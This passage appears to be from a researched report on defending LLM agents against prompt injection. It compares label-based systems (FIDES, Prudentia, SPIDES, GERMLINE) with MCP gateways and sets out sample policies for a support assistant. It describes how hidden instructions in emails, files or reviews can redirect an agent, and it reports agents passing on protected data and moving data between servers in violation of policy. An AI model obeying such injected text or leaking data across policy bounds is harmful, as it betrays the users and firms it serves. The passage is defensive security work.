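Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair. An ordinary agent in a sensitive setting would need a person to approve each consequential call, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only for calls that break a policy. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent finished without any approval. They also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model which policies apply so that it can avoid breaking them. These are the results with o3-mini:

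| Agent | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed across all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful. The comparison is convincing for firms that already require approvals, but labels would still make an agent less useful at a firm that lets it act freely.

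Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, meaning declare it trustworthy. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves time, but a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email would give it the authority of a trusted request. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful call caused by an injection, which is doubtful given how few of Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command.

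Garby and colleagues make endorsement part of the plan, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted text. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the agent's task was to pay a bill as a file instructed. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but also failed legitimate tasks that required it to act on a file. The planning model decides what to endorse, so a careless plan could still give an attacker's text too much authority.

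### Labels for MCP servers and websites

Labels are hard to apply to user-defined servers because the host can't see how a remote server produced a result. If one tool can return both public and private data, the host may have to treat every result as private. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) studies this problem with GERMLINE, a system that labels the outputs of MCP tools. With the most cautious labels, GERMLINE blocked all three attempts to post public information. When each call had its own label, it allowed two of the posts and blocked one.

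The support assistant's `run_query` has the same problem. A free-form SQL query can combine thousands of customers' records in one total, and the safest label for that total would allow only staff to read it. A tool such as `get_payments` returns one customer's records, so the server can easily label the result. Narrow tools therefore make labels more useful, as well as preventing some attacks.

GERMLINE otherwise caused little disruption in the test. An ordinary workload completed all 99 steps correctly, and no protected data leaked in 15 runs with a benign version of the tool. With the same benign tool but a system that checked only signatures and pinned versions, the agent itself passed on protected data in three of 15 runs.

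*MCPHunt* (2026) found similar problems in agents that used several MCP servers. Across five models, agents moved data between servers in violation of policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases. Prompt instructions reduced the rate to as little as 0.3%, but the effect varied between models. In a trial with one model, a guard outside the model that tracked sensitive data also reduced the rate.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to browsing by modifying Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets a model read web pages, click and type. It labels parts of a page separately because a shop's website may show its own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card on the same screen. The user lists the sites they trust, and the operators of those sites mark which parts are untrusted or private. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

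Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They tested a worst case by letting the attacker choose the output of any model that had read untrusted text. SPIDES still blocked every attack, because the host enforced the rules regardless of what the model wrote. It completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks across five current models. Under the same conditions, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, which requires approval when data moves between sites but doesn't control what happens within a site.

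These results depend on correct labels, which Zverev and colleagues wrote for their own websites. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any unlabelled content as trusted and public. If the operator forgets to mark customer reviews as untrusted, a hidden instruction in a review can reach the model. Operators of real websites would have to add and maintain these labels for users to get the same protection.

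### Gateways and who writes the policies

Instead of building such checks into every host, a firm can route all calls through a gateway, a program between the hosts and the servers that applies one set of policies. *Governed MCP* (2026) argues that MCP makes this practical because every tool call uses the same type of message, whichever agent framework sends it.

Proposed gateways and similar extensions control different things. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the operator chooses which of a server's tools the model can reach, so connecting a mailbox doesn't automatically let the model delete every message. In *SMCP* (2026), a policy engine checks each call and can allow it, deny it, mask part of the result, limit the number of calls or require further verification. For the support assistant, a gateway could hide customers' postal addresses and stop an employee's session after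 it had requested 30 customer records in an hour.

A gateway has less information than a host that tracks labels. It receives the arguments of a `post_reply` call but can't determine which words the model took from the ticket and which from a customer record. It could enforce a coarser rule, such as blocking calls to outside servers once a conversation has included a stranger's text. This requires grouping calls by conversation, but the protocol has not provided a session number since its July 2026 revision, so the host would have to supply its own identifier. The gateway also can't check actions that don't pass through it, such as loading an image in the employee's chat program.

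The firm has to write most of the policies, because only it knows which customers may see which records and which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assigns security teams the job of keeping an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take. Server developers can help by labelling their tools' results. But Shaikh and Montaruli concluded from vendors' responses to their reports that no layer of the software takes responsibility for agent security.

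For the support assistant, a workable set of policies could be short:

| Tool | Policy | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| `get_payments` | Only for the customer who opened the current ticket | Too much detail about that customer |
| `post_reply` | Only if the ticket's author may read everything used in the reply | A false or rude reply |
| `translate` | Only the ticket's text, without contact details | The translation company learns about the complaint |
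| `start_refund` | Only after an employee approves the customer and amount | A refund approved by mistake |

Each rule is simple enough for a program to check. The firm would have to give up `run_query`, start a new session for each ticket and update the policies when it adds a tool. An employee who needs a figure for the whole firm could use a separate session without tickets or outside tools.

Little public evidence shows how well label-based systems work in companies. The tests of CaMeL, FIDES, Prudentia and SPIDES all used simulated tasks or websites. Zverev and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most defences in use are probabilistic, such as model training and filters. In May 2026 the NSA judged that security proxies designed for MCP "remain limited and are still maturing" and advised caution in using them with sensitive data. Simpler restrictions are available to ordinary users,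 including GitHub's lockdown mode, which keeps outsiders' text from the model, and ChatGPT's limits on the domains an email tool may send to.
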